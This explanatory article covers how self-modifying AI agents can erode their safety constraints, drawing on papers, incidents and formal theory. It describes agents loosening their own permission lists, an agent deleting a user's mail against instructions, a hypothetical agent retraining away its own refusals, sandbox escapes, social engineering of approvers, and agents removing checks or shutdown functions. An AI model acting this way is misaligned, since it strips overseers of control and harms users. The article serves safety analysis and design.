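# Self-modifying and agent-designed AI agents: how control over code and deployment can erode safety constraints

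## How an agent can change itself, and where its constraints are kept

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, memory, tools and permissions that let it act over many steps, such as by running commands, editing files or sending email. Before an agent starts work, its developers and users set limits on what it may do, called initial constraints. They may train these constraints into the model, write them into the instructions or enforce them from outside. Some agents can change the parts that hold these constraints by rewriting their own code, retraining the model they run on, storing lessons for later use, or building and starting other agents. A constraint may then disappear by accident, because a version of the agent without it scores better, or because it interferes with a goal.

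In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, reported asking an agent built on the OpenClaw framework to suggest which emails to delete and to take no action until told to. By Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation to make room. The instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting mail while Yue typed orders to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* relies on the same account, so the explanation of the cause is Yue's own diagnosis. If it is right, the instruction was lost without anyone removing it, because it existed only in the conversation. Compaction would not have affected the same rule if it had been in the program that executes the agent's commands.

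### The parts of an agent

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It treats the running state (the current conversation and temporary plans) separately, because the agent usually discards it when a task ends. Yue's instruction was part of that running state. To follow what happens to constraints, it helps to treat memory and tools as separate from the scaffold, and to add two parts further from the model, permissions and the deployment path.

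A model's trained refusals are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. A model declines to write ransomware because training made declining the likely response, and no line of text or code states the rule. Changing that learned behavior takes more training, which requires data, computing power and write access to the weights. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a weight change can't be rolled back precisely, as a text edit can. A developer who kept the old weights can restore all of them, but can't undo just one of the things the model learned since. An agent that reaches its model through a company's interface usually can't alter the weights, but its refusals can still weaken, because a model's response also depends on everything in its context.

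An agent's memory carries preferences, corrections and summaries of earlier jobs from one session to the next. It often also holds standing instructions such as "ask before deleting anything", which the agent can change just by writing to a file or database, as it does in its normal work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates permission to store an item from authority to let it influence a later decision. For example, a web page saved for reference may be harmless until the agent reads it back as an instruction.

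Tools are the functions through which the model acts, such as a command shell or an email client, and their code can hold constraints. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an agent whose file editor will not create a file over an existing one. The agent is also allowed to rewrite its tools, so it could remove this check. The model reads in its shell tool's description that it has no internet access. If the container around the agent blocks the network, rewriting that description would not give the agent access.

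The scaffold, in the narrower sense used here, is the code that assembles the prompt, passes on tool calls, decides when to stop and runs checks. It contains both system-prompt rules, which the model usually follows, and coded checks, which run regardless of how the model responds to them. In its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic explains that the software enforces permission rules, while instructions in the prompt or the project's instruction file only shape what the model attempts. Changing a system-prompt rule or a coded check takes an edit to text or code, which Ren and colleagues describe as faster and easier to reverse than retraining. An agent with write access to its own scaffold can delete a coded check about as easily as a system-prompt rule.

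Permissions determine which folders the agent may write to, whether it can reach the network, and which passwords it holds. In Claude Code, users and administrators write rules in settings files that deny an action, require approval first, or allow it. The program applies them in that order, so a narrow "allow" cannot make an exception to a broad "deny". When a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves a new rule in the project folder, and the rule applies to later sessions. Some of the agent's limits are therefore stored in the same folder that it edits. Anthropic treats this configuration as a protected path, so the program never approves a write there automatically, except in a mode that skips permission prompts and in some planning sessions where that mode is available. Organisations can also place rules in managed settings, which other settings files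 cannot override.

Rules that match the text of a command can miss variants of that command. For example, a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` does not catch `git -C . push`. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that have to hold, because a sandbox restricts what a process can reach regardless of how the command is written. OpenAI makes the same division in its coding agent, Codex, where the sandbox determines where Codex can write and whether it has network access, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. The default sandbox for local use turns network access off, and OpenAI documents the configuration line that turns it on.

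Changed code reaches a running system through the deployment path, typically a pull request (a proposed set of changes), automated tests, an approval and a release. Human review is part of this path. If a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub requires approvals, a person who asks the Copilot agent for a change cannot supply the approval, so another reviewer must, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Automated workflows, which may have access to secrets, also wait by default until a person starts them, but administrators can turn off that wait. Since September 2026, administrators can also let an AI reviewer's approval count toward the required number. This option is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

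Models are also taking over the review of single actions. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Codex can send its approval requests to a reviewer agent, which OpenAI describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. That is correct about access rights, but the constraint used to require a person's agreement, and changing one setting now lets a model give it instead.

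### The update notation

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use a compact notation that has become common in this literature. They write the agent's state as

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

where M is the model, mem the memory, T the tools and W the workflow, meaning the order in which the scaffold calls the other parts and combines their results. The agent works on a task and leaves a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations it met and actions it took. It receives feedback r, which may be a test result, a user's rating or its own critique. An update function f then produces the next state:

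θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The function f may change one or more components, and it is applied again after each task. Designers look for the f that maximizes the sum of a utility u(τ, r) over all tasks, where u typically measures performance. The sum has no term for the initial constraints. A constraint survives if f happens to leave it unchanged, or if someone has written it into u or f.

Permissions and the deployment path have no separate symbol. Lin and colleagues, who use nearly the same four-part state, count changes to sandbox boundaries and permission models as changes to the agent's architecture, their version of W. If the agent can't change its permissions or deployment path, they are outside θ. The same rule in the same file is therefore part of θ for an agent that can write to the file, but not for one that can't.

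The same goes for f itself. In most systems, f is a fixed program that researchers wrote; the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the search and reinforcement-learning procedures behind agents that improve their own prompts. When part of f lies inside θ, an update can alter the procedure that makes and judges the next update. For example, f might contain the line "reject any version that fails the safety tests", and the agent might be able to edit that line. An update that deletes it must still pass the tests, but it may well do so, since the deletion doesn't change how the agent answers the test questions. Once the line is deleted, later updates no longer have to pass the tests.

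Lin and colleagues argue that parts of f are in general components of θ, and that a self-evolving agent has no immutable anchor because even its defences can be changed. Actual systems have not gone that far. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs so that the agent could rewrite its own improvement procedure, which included a fixed step in the system's predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine. But they kept the evaluator (the test that scores a proposed change), the task data, the underlying model and the number of rounds outside the agent's control, partly to stop it from gaming its evaluation. In their main experiments, they also fixed the rule for choosing which versions to build on. They leave it to future work to give the agent control over more of these parts.

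### One update cycle

An imaginary coding agent fixes bugs. Its scaffold contains a check that makes it stop and ask the user before running any command that deletes files. On a trial set of 20 bugs it solves 14, and the logs show that in four of the six failures the agent ran out of time while waiting for an answer.

The agent reads the logs and proposes removing the check from its scaffold. A script evaluates the changed version on the same 20 bugs, and the new version solves 17. The update gate, the rule or person that decides whether a proposed change takes effect, accepts the change because 17 is higher than the previous version's 14. The new version then runs for real users, and the agent uses the resulting logs to propose its next change. Every step worked as its designers intended, but the check was lost because the evaluator counted only solved bugs.

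Chen and colleagues split the gate's decision into an estimate of how useful a change is and a separate check of whether it is authorised. The bug-fixing agent had only the estimate. They caution that passing the check establishes compliance only with the controls that somebody thought to include. Lin and colleagues add a set-up stage before the cycle, in which developers define the starting state and the rules that all later versions should preserve. If the agent can change those rules too, there is no fixed standard for measuring drift.

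A system can accept a new version of an agent without replacing the old one. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, every variant that runs at all enters an archive with its score, and the system is more likely to build on variants with better scores. The unmodified original stays in the archive, so it is easy to go back to. Lin and colleagues regard it as typical for an agent to be updated in place, with the previous version not kept.

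### What counts as self-evolving

Lin and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if it meets three conditions. Directed optimisation means a signal of success, such as a reward or a written critique, steers the changes. Persistence across sessions means the changes outlast the current conversation. Autonomous control means the agent decides when and what to change without a person approving each step, although people may still set outer limits.

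Familiar systems differ in which of the three conditions they meet. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that learned from human ratings, improved in a directed and lasting way, but people ran the process. MemGPT, which stores material for later retrieval, does so lastingly and without prompting, but it is classified as only accumulating information because no signal of success guides it. ChatGPT is classified as meeting none of the conditions, which fits the original chatbot better than later versions with saved memory. Reflexion, an agent that writes critiques of its failed attempts and reads them before the next one, meets all three.

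Chen and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires only that an agent's own experience updates some reusable state and thereby changes its later behaviour. Undirected accumulation can therefore count, but a system that only looks things up in a fixed collection of documents does not. The broader definition is more useful for studying what happens to constraints, because accumulated notes can bury an instruction whether or not the accumulation is directed. It still excludes the case of Yue's inbox, where a software routine for saving space caused the loss of the instruction.

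### Modifying, fine-tuning, designing and deploying

Discussions of self-improving AI often conflate four activities that put constraints at risk in different ways. One is self-modification, in which an agent makes a lasting change to its own model, scaffold, memory, tools or permissions. An agent can lose a constraint this way only by altering or overriding something already in place.

Fine-tuning, which is mostly done by people, is further training of an existing model on new examples. An agent that fine-tunes a model modifies itself only if the new weights replace the ones it runs on. Fine-tuning can make a model less safe as a side effect. Shao and colleagues found that this happened when models were trained on data they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

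An agent that designs another agent produces the new agent's scaffold, training or configuration, and can itself stay unchanged. In one comparison set-up used by Zhang and colleagues, the original agent writes every new version but adopts none of the improvements. A constraint can be lost by omission in this process, because a new agent has only the checks that its designer copies or writes.

Deployment starts an agent running and gives it computing power, credentials and perhaps users. Until then, its design can do nothing. Whoever deploys the agent, whether a person or another agent, also chooses its access rights, which may be wider than any the designer held. These activities can overlap. An agent that edits a copy of its own code and runs the copy has designed and deployed a successor, and if the copy replaces the original, the agent has also modified itself.

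### Refusal rate and attack success rate

Experiments that test whether constraints survive usually report two numbers. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model or agent declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks that produce the harmful result. Testers send a fixed list of requests, such as requests for malicious code, and a judge (often another model) classifies the responses.

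The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100 per cent, because an agent can accept a request and then fail at it. Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent before and after it had stored strategies from earlier work, with no change to its weights. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Afterwards, the agent neither refused nor carried out the remaining quarter of the requests. The attack success rate therefore depends on both compliance and skill, and it can rise just because an agent has become more capable. Both rates also apply only to harmful requests, so neither would have captured the deletions in Yue's case, where the request was harmless.

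## Bounded and unbounded autonomy

A harmless request can also lead an agent to loosen its own limits. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) describes a user who asked for a new file in a home directory where the agent was not allowed to write. The agent added the directory to its list of permitted write locations, though nobody had asked it to widen its permissions, and then created the file.

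The agent could do this because it could edit the list of locations it was allowed to write to. Under bounded autonomy, an agent chooses its actions within limits it cannot change. Under unbounded autonomy, it can also widen or remove those limits. A bounded agent may still learn. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, allows an assistant to adapt within its bounds as long as what it learns can't take it beyond them. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) has a similar rule for security. People decide in advance which actions need review, and the agent "operates within the policy; it does not author it."

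An agent can be bounded in one respect and unbounded in another. If a container blocks its network access but it can edit the file that holds its system prompt, it is bounded in its network access and unbounded in its instructions. In the software that Hossain and Mahmud studied, the developers decided which settings the agent could change. It may turn on tools or change its schedule, but a check blocks changes to the settings that control where it may write, who may message it and which commands it must not run. Without that check, a frontier OpenAI model widened its limits on 25 of the 72 requests, all 72 of which gave it permission to change its settings. The user had specified the change in 17 of those 25 cases, but in the other 8 had only described a goal, and loosening a limit was the shortest way to reach it.

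### Running time and capability

An agent can run unattended for months and stay bounded, although people often use "autonomy" to mean how long an agent works without supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that has only a calculator and processes large volumes of sums in the background. Nobody watches it, but it has no means of changing its limits. By contrast, the agent that gave itself access to the home directory did so during a single request.

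Capability is also a separate matter. A more capable model is more likely to find a way to change its limits, but only if one exists. With the check removed, even a small model that Hossain and Mahmud ran locally saved a forbidden setting on 7 of 12 requests. A far stronger model with no configuration tool could not have done so that way. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) separate an agent's competence (what it can infer or plan) from its affordances (the actions its software lets it express) and its authority (the effects that the surrounding system permits). They argue that greater competence does not by itself justify greater authority.

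### What the autonomy scales measure

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade systems on five levels by how much of the program's flow the model controls. At the first level, the model produces text that has no effect on the program's flow. At the second, it chooses between paths that a developer wrote, and at the third, it picks a tool and its inputs. At the fourth, a multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop, though people still determine which functions exist. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code.

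Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents of this last kind. Using product marketing and earlier research, they assess how rising autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety, and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. The step to the top level matters most for security. Below it, developers control the code available to the agent and can, for example, block contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open breaches that no developer foresaw, and it can keep creating processes outside the guardrails, which cover only what people thought of. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy to set against these harms. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error only by cross-checking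 different warning systems.

They also report the opposing view, that fully autonomous systems could offset human error or, as artificial general intelligence, help with problems such as climate change and hunger. They answer that people should keep some control even over such a system. They weigh foreseeable benefits against foreseeable harms but present no measurements.

The argument's scope depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined. Mitchell and colleagues' introduction describes a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale omits that condition. By the scale alone, Claude Code and Codex are already at the top, even when sandboxed. So is the Darwin Gödel Machine, although researchers kept the outer loop that runs its updates fixed. The argument is much stronger against agents that meet the introduction's narrower definition,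 which is close to unbounded autonomy.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Developers choose the level, and the same model with the same tools could work at any level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts these levels and adds an independent axis for what the system can perceive and affect.

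The user's role doesn't determine whether the agent can change its own limits. Suppose a user lists the actions that need approval, and the agent works freely on everything else. On this scale, the user is an approver. But if the agent may edit the file containing the list without asking, it can remove actions until nothing needs approval.

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate covers one set of technical specifications and one environment, and a change to either can invalidate it. A self-evolving agent could therefore invalidate its certificate with every update. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with access rights, where the approved scope no longer matches the running agent once it has installed a plugin or rewritten its system prompt.

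The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, looks at the whole process of building AI systems. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which a system makes itself meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to improve further. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's first essay, Jackson asks how to tell this loop apart from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The institute says there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

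The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, bases the distinction on human intervention. It uses "AI R&D automation" to mean that AI systems do a growing share of the research while people set priorities and judge results, and notes that "recursive self-improvement" often means the full automation of that process. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) describes a loop in which an AI system proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor, with no human involved. Current practice falls short of full automation. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's statement that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct.

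These definitions measure how much of the development loop people have handed over. A fully automated loop could still be bounded if the system could not change its evaluator or computing budget. An agent can also remove one of its limits without getting better at its work, which is not recursive self-improvement.

### A test for constraints

A constraint binds an agent only if no sequence of permitted actions can change it. To state this more exactly, let s₀ be the initial state of the whole system, including its files, settings and model weights. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the system will carry out for the agent in state s. The constraint c binds if, for every sequence of actions

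a₁, a₂, …, aₙ with each aᵢ in A(sᵢ₋₁),

c still limits the agent in the resulting state sₙ.

The set A depends on the state because one action can make others available. Hossain and Mahmud's check blocks every forbidden change made through the configuration tool. But the check allows the agent to use that tool to turn on a command shell, which counts as an ability, and from the shell the agent can rewrite the settings file directly. These two permitted steps undo the limit, so the limit fails the test. Hossain and Mahmud acknowledge this and warn that anyone relying on the check must not give the agent a shell.

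An action is "permitted" here if the system will carry it out, so prohibiting an action in the prompt does not change A(s). The condition also requires that c still *limits the agent*, because a rule can remain unchanged in its file while the agent starts a successor that the rule does not cover.

Computer scientists have studied a similar test for fifty years. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in operating systems*, asked whether a user or program could ever acquire a particular right to an object, such as the right to write to a file. They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in the same year for which an algorithm can answer it in time proportional to the system's size. So designers who want a definite answer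 have to keep the permission system simple enough to check. That is harder when an agent can create new files, accounts and agents, because the number of possible states then has no upper limit.

### Three harmless rights

An imaginary company uses an agent to maintain its machine-learning code. The agent runs on a model that the company trained to refuse certain requests. At every restart, the server fetches the newest version of that model from a registry, a store of finished models. The company grants the agent three rights:

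- It may edit the repository that holds the training script and the list of training data. An edit changes text and leaves the running model alone.
- It may start training jobs, which run the script in the repository and save the new weights in a working folder. With the approved script and data, a job produces another model that refuses the same requests.
- It may publish weights to the registry, which accepts only the output of the company's own training jobs. Every job so far has used the approved script and data.

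Any two of these rights are still harmless without the third. An agent that can edit the training recipe and run training can produce an altered model, but it can't put that model on a server. An agent that can train and publish can release only models made with the approved recipe. An agent that can edit and publish can change the recipe, but it can release only old weights because it can't train new ones.

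Now the company asks the agent to finish a larger share of its maintenance jobs. According to the logs, the model declined several of them, including a request to write a test that attacks the company's own login page. The agent removes the refusal examples from the data list, starts a training job and finds that the new model completes more jobs. It publishes the weights. The server loads them at the next restart, and the agent then runs on a model that rarely refuses anything.

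The agent stayed within its rights throughout and did not need to want its refusals removed. It had no direct write access to its own weights. The refusals already failed the test when the company granted the last of the three rights, before the agent had used any of those rights.

Zhang and Zhang's proposal shows what it takes to catch such a case. When users grant authority, they also fix a ceiling B, the set of effects that the agent may ever produce under that grant. The permissions in force at time t may shrink freely, or grow if the evidence supports it, but the system always cuts them back to the ceiling:

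Pₜ = Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ B

where Pₜᵖʳᵒᵖ stands for the permissions proposed at that moment. Zhang and Zhang prove that, under certain assumptions, no change to the agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that users have set. In the imaginary company, however, editing, training and publishing are all inside B. The agent respects the ceiling at every step, and the refusals disappear anyway. Zhang and Zhang say plainly that the theorem does not establish whether the current agent is acceptable. For that they add a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that a grant survives. If a switch of model is not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant, and the new model can't use the old one's rights until somebody renews them.

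The company could also restrict the server to loading a model whose digital fingerprint a person has entered on a separate system. The agent would keep all three rights and lose only the power to choose its own model. If the company kept the fingerprint in the repository, the agent could edit it and undo the protection.

Software that enforces each right correctly may still let a user grant a bad combination of rights. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for confining agents that extend themselves, acknowledges that the system lets a user give one agent access to both a project's source code and any network host.

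### Is the line a matter of degree?

Mitchell and colleagues say that autonomy is a sliding scale, and some designs seem to fall between bounded and unbounded. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) distinguishes between systems with tools and stop conditions that people fix in advance and "governable adaptive" systems. An adaptive system may change its tools or start directing other agents, as long as it stays within explicit governance rules.

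The distinction between bounded and unbounded autonomy is much easier to apply to one limit at a time. An adaptive system is unbounded in its choice of tools but still bounded by the governance rules if it cannot rewrite them. Agents differ in how many of their limits they can change and how much those limits matter.

Enforcement is harder, because a sandbox is software and a sufficiently skilled agent may find a flaw in it. Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, counts three major incidents in which agents evaded their sandboxes and then took unauthorised actions, including breaking into online sites. If escape depends on skill, whether an agent has "no means" of changing a limit depends partly on its capability after all.

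That part of the objection is right, because the test applies to a description of a system, and the description may be wrong. Zhang and Zhang exclude defects in the monitor from their proof, and *L3M* leaves out side channels, which leak information indirectly. Even when a limit passes the test on paper, people still need to try to break it in practice. But engineers can repair a hole in a sandbox once they know of it. When a configuration tool lets an agent change its own limits, the tool is working as its developers intended, so reporting it as a bug won't fix the problem.

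### Persuading the people who set the limits

Someone can always change an agent's limits, so an agent that can persuade that person can get them changed. Moody reports that agents in a UK AI Security Institute evaluation created fake human identities and used them for social engineering. Feng and colleagues worry that a misaligned agent could gradually lead an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions.

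One answer is to keep decisions about limits out of the conversation. Hossain and Mahmud's check blocks chat requests to widen the agent's reach, even from the owner, because the tool can't distinguish the owner from a stranger whose message the agent is reading. The owner has to edit the settings file by hand. L3M applies the same principle to everything an agent reads, so a persuasive file may change what the model attempts but not the agent's permissions. It doesn't protect against a persuaded owner, though, because a person writes the original grant of permissions.

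Zhang and Zhang let an agent's test results and track record count towards wider permissions below the ceiling, but they note that the agent may be able to produce this evidence itself. A stronger guarantee requires something the agent doesn't control, such as an independent evaluator or a fresh signature from a person.

A limit can pass the test and still fail if the agent persuades its owner to lift it by deception, because the test counts only the agent's own actions. But a person whose approval is required can refuse or ask for a second opinion, a check that is missing when the agent can write to its own settings. This advantage shrinks when another model does the approving, as in Claude Code's auto mode. The agent can influence the reviewing model by writing text, so the test has to cover that model too.

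### Wide autonomy within firm limits

Zhang and Zhang propose letting an agent earn more authority through performance, up to "a bound that no performance can move." They reject fixed grants of authority, whether broad or narrow. A broad grant passes excess authority to later versions of the agent, which the user never evaluated. A narrow one eventually stops a useful agent from finishing its work, or produces so many confirmation requests that users tire of them.

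Limits on an agent's actions need not make it less useful. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) compares an agent whose actions had to pass validation and confirmation with one that had more actions available and fewer checks. The constrained agent completed 23 of 25 tasks, while the other completed 17 and made two unsafe changes. The test was small, and the paper advocates the constrained design.

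Feng and colleagues think the risks of agents with no user involvement may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They accept that careful development may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and note that a user's intervention can sometimes make the result worse. Ginns and colleagues similarly argue that oversight may allow recursive self-improvement to happen more safely, with people still in control.

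This position is closer to Mitchell and colleagues' than the title of their paper suggests. They favour semi-autonomous agents and call for methods to verify that an agent can't override the constraints people set. Zhang and Zhang's ceiling is an attempt at such a constraint. The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can enforce such limits on an agent that writes and runs its own code.

Zhang and Zhang's proof depends on four assumptions. An external monitor must control every protected effect, and no action may do more than the monitor has verified. An agent must not pass on more authority than it holds, and it must be unable to alter the monitor. Hossain and Mahmud's check no longer meets the first assumption once the agent has a shell, which most coding agents need. For those agents, the limit has to be enforced beneath the shell, by the operating system or on another machine.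 If a developer can't show that the limit is enforced this way, Mitchell and colleagues' case for not building the agent still stands.

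## What theory says about agents that rewrite themselves

If nothing outside an agent stops it from changing its own limits, those limits last only until it has a reason to change them. Since the early 2000s, theorists have studied what those reasons might be, mostly using idealised agents with an explicit goal. They write the goal as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability.

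### A machine that proves its changes are improvements

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. One part of the program deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. Another part searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and the utility function u. It looks for a replacement program together with a proof that

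u(switch to the replacement now) > u(keep running the present code).

When the search finds such a pair, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. So the whole update function f is part of θ, but a change to f must first pass the current f.

If the axioms are consistent, the machine's optimality theorem guarantees that making the switch has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This is stronger than saying that the rewrite is an improvement, because continuing to run the present code keeps open every rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine therefore won't take a small gain that blocks a larger one. The proof must also account for any further changes the new code will make.

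The guarantee depends on the quality of u and the axioms. If the axioms are consistent but describe the world wrongly, a valid proof can lead to a bad change. The machine must also skip any improvement it can't prove to be one, either because no proof exists or because finding one would take too long.

The theorem protects a constraint only as far as u rewards it. Schmidhuber notes that if the highest reward comes from repeating one action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A safety check that uses computing time and adds nothing to u could be deleted for the same reason. In a relaxed version, the machine accepts any change that provably makes things no worse, so it could drop even a check that doesn't lower u.

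Builders of self-rewriting coding agents have found such proofs impractical, and the Darwin Gödel Machine replaces them with tests. Proofs can also cover too little. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) analyses agents that must prove only that each edit immediately increases utility. Even if every edit passes, together they can let the agent move among models so flexible that a good fit to past data no longer guarantees good predictions on new data.

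### Why an agent would protect its goal

Schmidhuber's machine may change its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues more generally that agents will tend to keep their goals. An agent that wants to win chess games, for example, will probably win fewer if its future self wants something else. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless designers explicitly counteract them. The paper also discusses exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

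Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the argument depends on how an agent evaluates the future. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. A bug lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Three kinds of agent would respond differently:

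- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have by then. It enters the command, because every future then scores 1. Afterwards it no longer cares about chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to go on collecting its score.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes that its future self will act as it does now. Entering the command seems to make no difference, so it may do so by accident.
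- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees how the change would affect its later moves. It doesn't enter the command, because a future self that is satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

The realistic agent values an action as

Q = E[u(next outcome) + γ · V(what the changed agent does afterwards)]

where E is the expected value, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later outcomes less weight, and both u and V use the present goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version will also choose optimally by the original utility function. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) relied on a rule that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. The newer result holds however the agent breaks ties.

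The theorem covers changes to the agent's utility function but not to its inputs, so a realistic agent might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. It will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. And it may keep its goal but rewrite itself to stop exploring. Designers often make a learning agent try some actions at random to learn more about the world, but these actions usually lower its expected utility.

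### Keeping the goal and removing the check

An agent can lose a safety check in the same way. Suppose the bug-fixing agent from the earlier example is a realistic agent whose utility function counts the bugs it will fix in the next 20 jobs. The software around it still makes it ask before deleting files. With this check in place, it expects to fix 14 bugs. It can make either of two changes.

It could change its goal to the number of tickets it closes. It predicts that it would then close all 20 tickets but fix only 2 bugs. A hedonistic agent would score this future by the new goal, at 20, and accept the change. The realistic agent scores it by its present goal, at 2, and rejects the change because 2 is less than 14.

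If the agent instead removes the check, it expects to fix 17 bugs and delete one file that a user needed. Its utility function has no term for lost files, so this option scores 17, and the agent removes the check.

The agent's goal stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the initial utility function and assume that it captures what the designers want. Here the designers also wanted users to keep their files, but they put that requirement only in the check, not in the utility function. An agent that preserves its goal therefore may not preserve its designers' constraints.

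The designers could subtract a penalty c for each needed file that the agent deletes. Removing the check would then score 17 − c, so the agent would keep the check if c were greater than 3. But this works only if the designers anticipate the harm and set the penalty high enough. A check that asks a person is useful partly because it can catch harms nobody anticipated.

Supervision can deter the agent from removing the check. Suppose there is no penalty, but with probability q a person notices the removal and shuts the agent down before it fixes anything. Removing the check is now worth 17(1 − q), which is more than 14 only if q is below about 18 per cent. However, better monitoring also gives the agent a reason to hide the change or prevent the shutdown.

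### Passing a shutdown button on to successors

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function that would give an agent no reason to resist shutdown. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. In their simplest case, the agent has a shutdown button. It should pursue its normal goal unless someone presses the button, in which case it should stop. It should neither prevent nor cause a press, and any successors it builds should obey shutdown too.

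A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't achieve this. If the reward is less than the agent expects from carrying on, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If the reward is more, the agent has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing harm. Designers could add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button, but Soares and colleagues expect that a capable agent would look for methods the penalties don't cover.

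*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) makes a more careful proposal. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, N is an action's utility if nobody presses the shutdown button, and S is its utility under a separate shutdown goal if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives S plus a compensation of N − S. The total is N in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by giving up utility to influence whether somebody presses the button.

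Unfortunately, the compensation also cancels the agent's interest in whether its successors will shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing the software that will control heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose that including a shutdown function takes a little extra time:

| | N | S | Compensation (N − S) | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include shutdown | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
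| Leave it out | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the shutdown function, even though the machines would then keep running after the shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent makes this choice no matter how little time it saves or how bad the failure to shut down would be.

The same utility function makes the agent act as if nobody will press the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the coin has always landed heads whenever the button isn't pressed. This raises the agent's expected utility to 10, so it builds the device.

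Soares and colleagues leave open how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. If preserving it took priority over everything else, the agent might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) finds that the difficulty goes beyond this one formula. It proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a whole class of environments in which an agent can turn itself off or tamper with its reward. A solution for a particular environment may still exist, as may one that uses several separate objectives.

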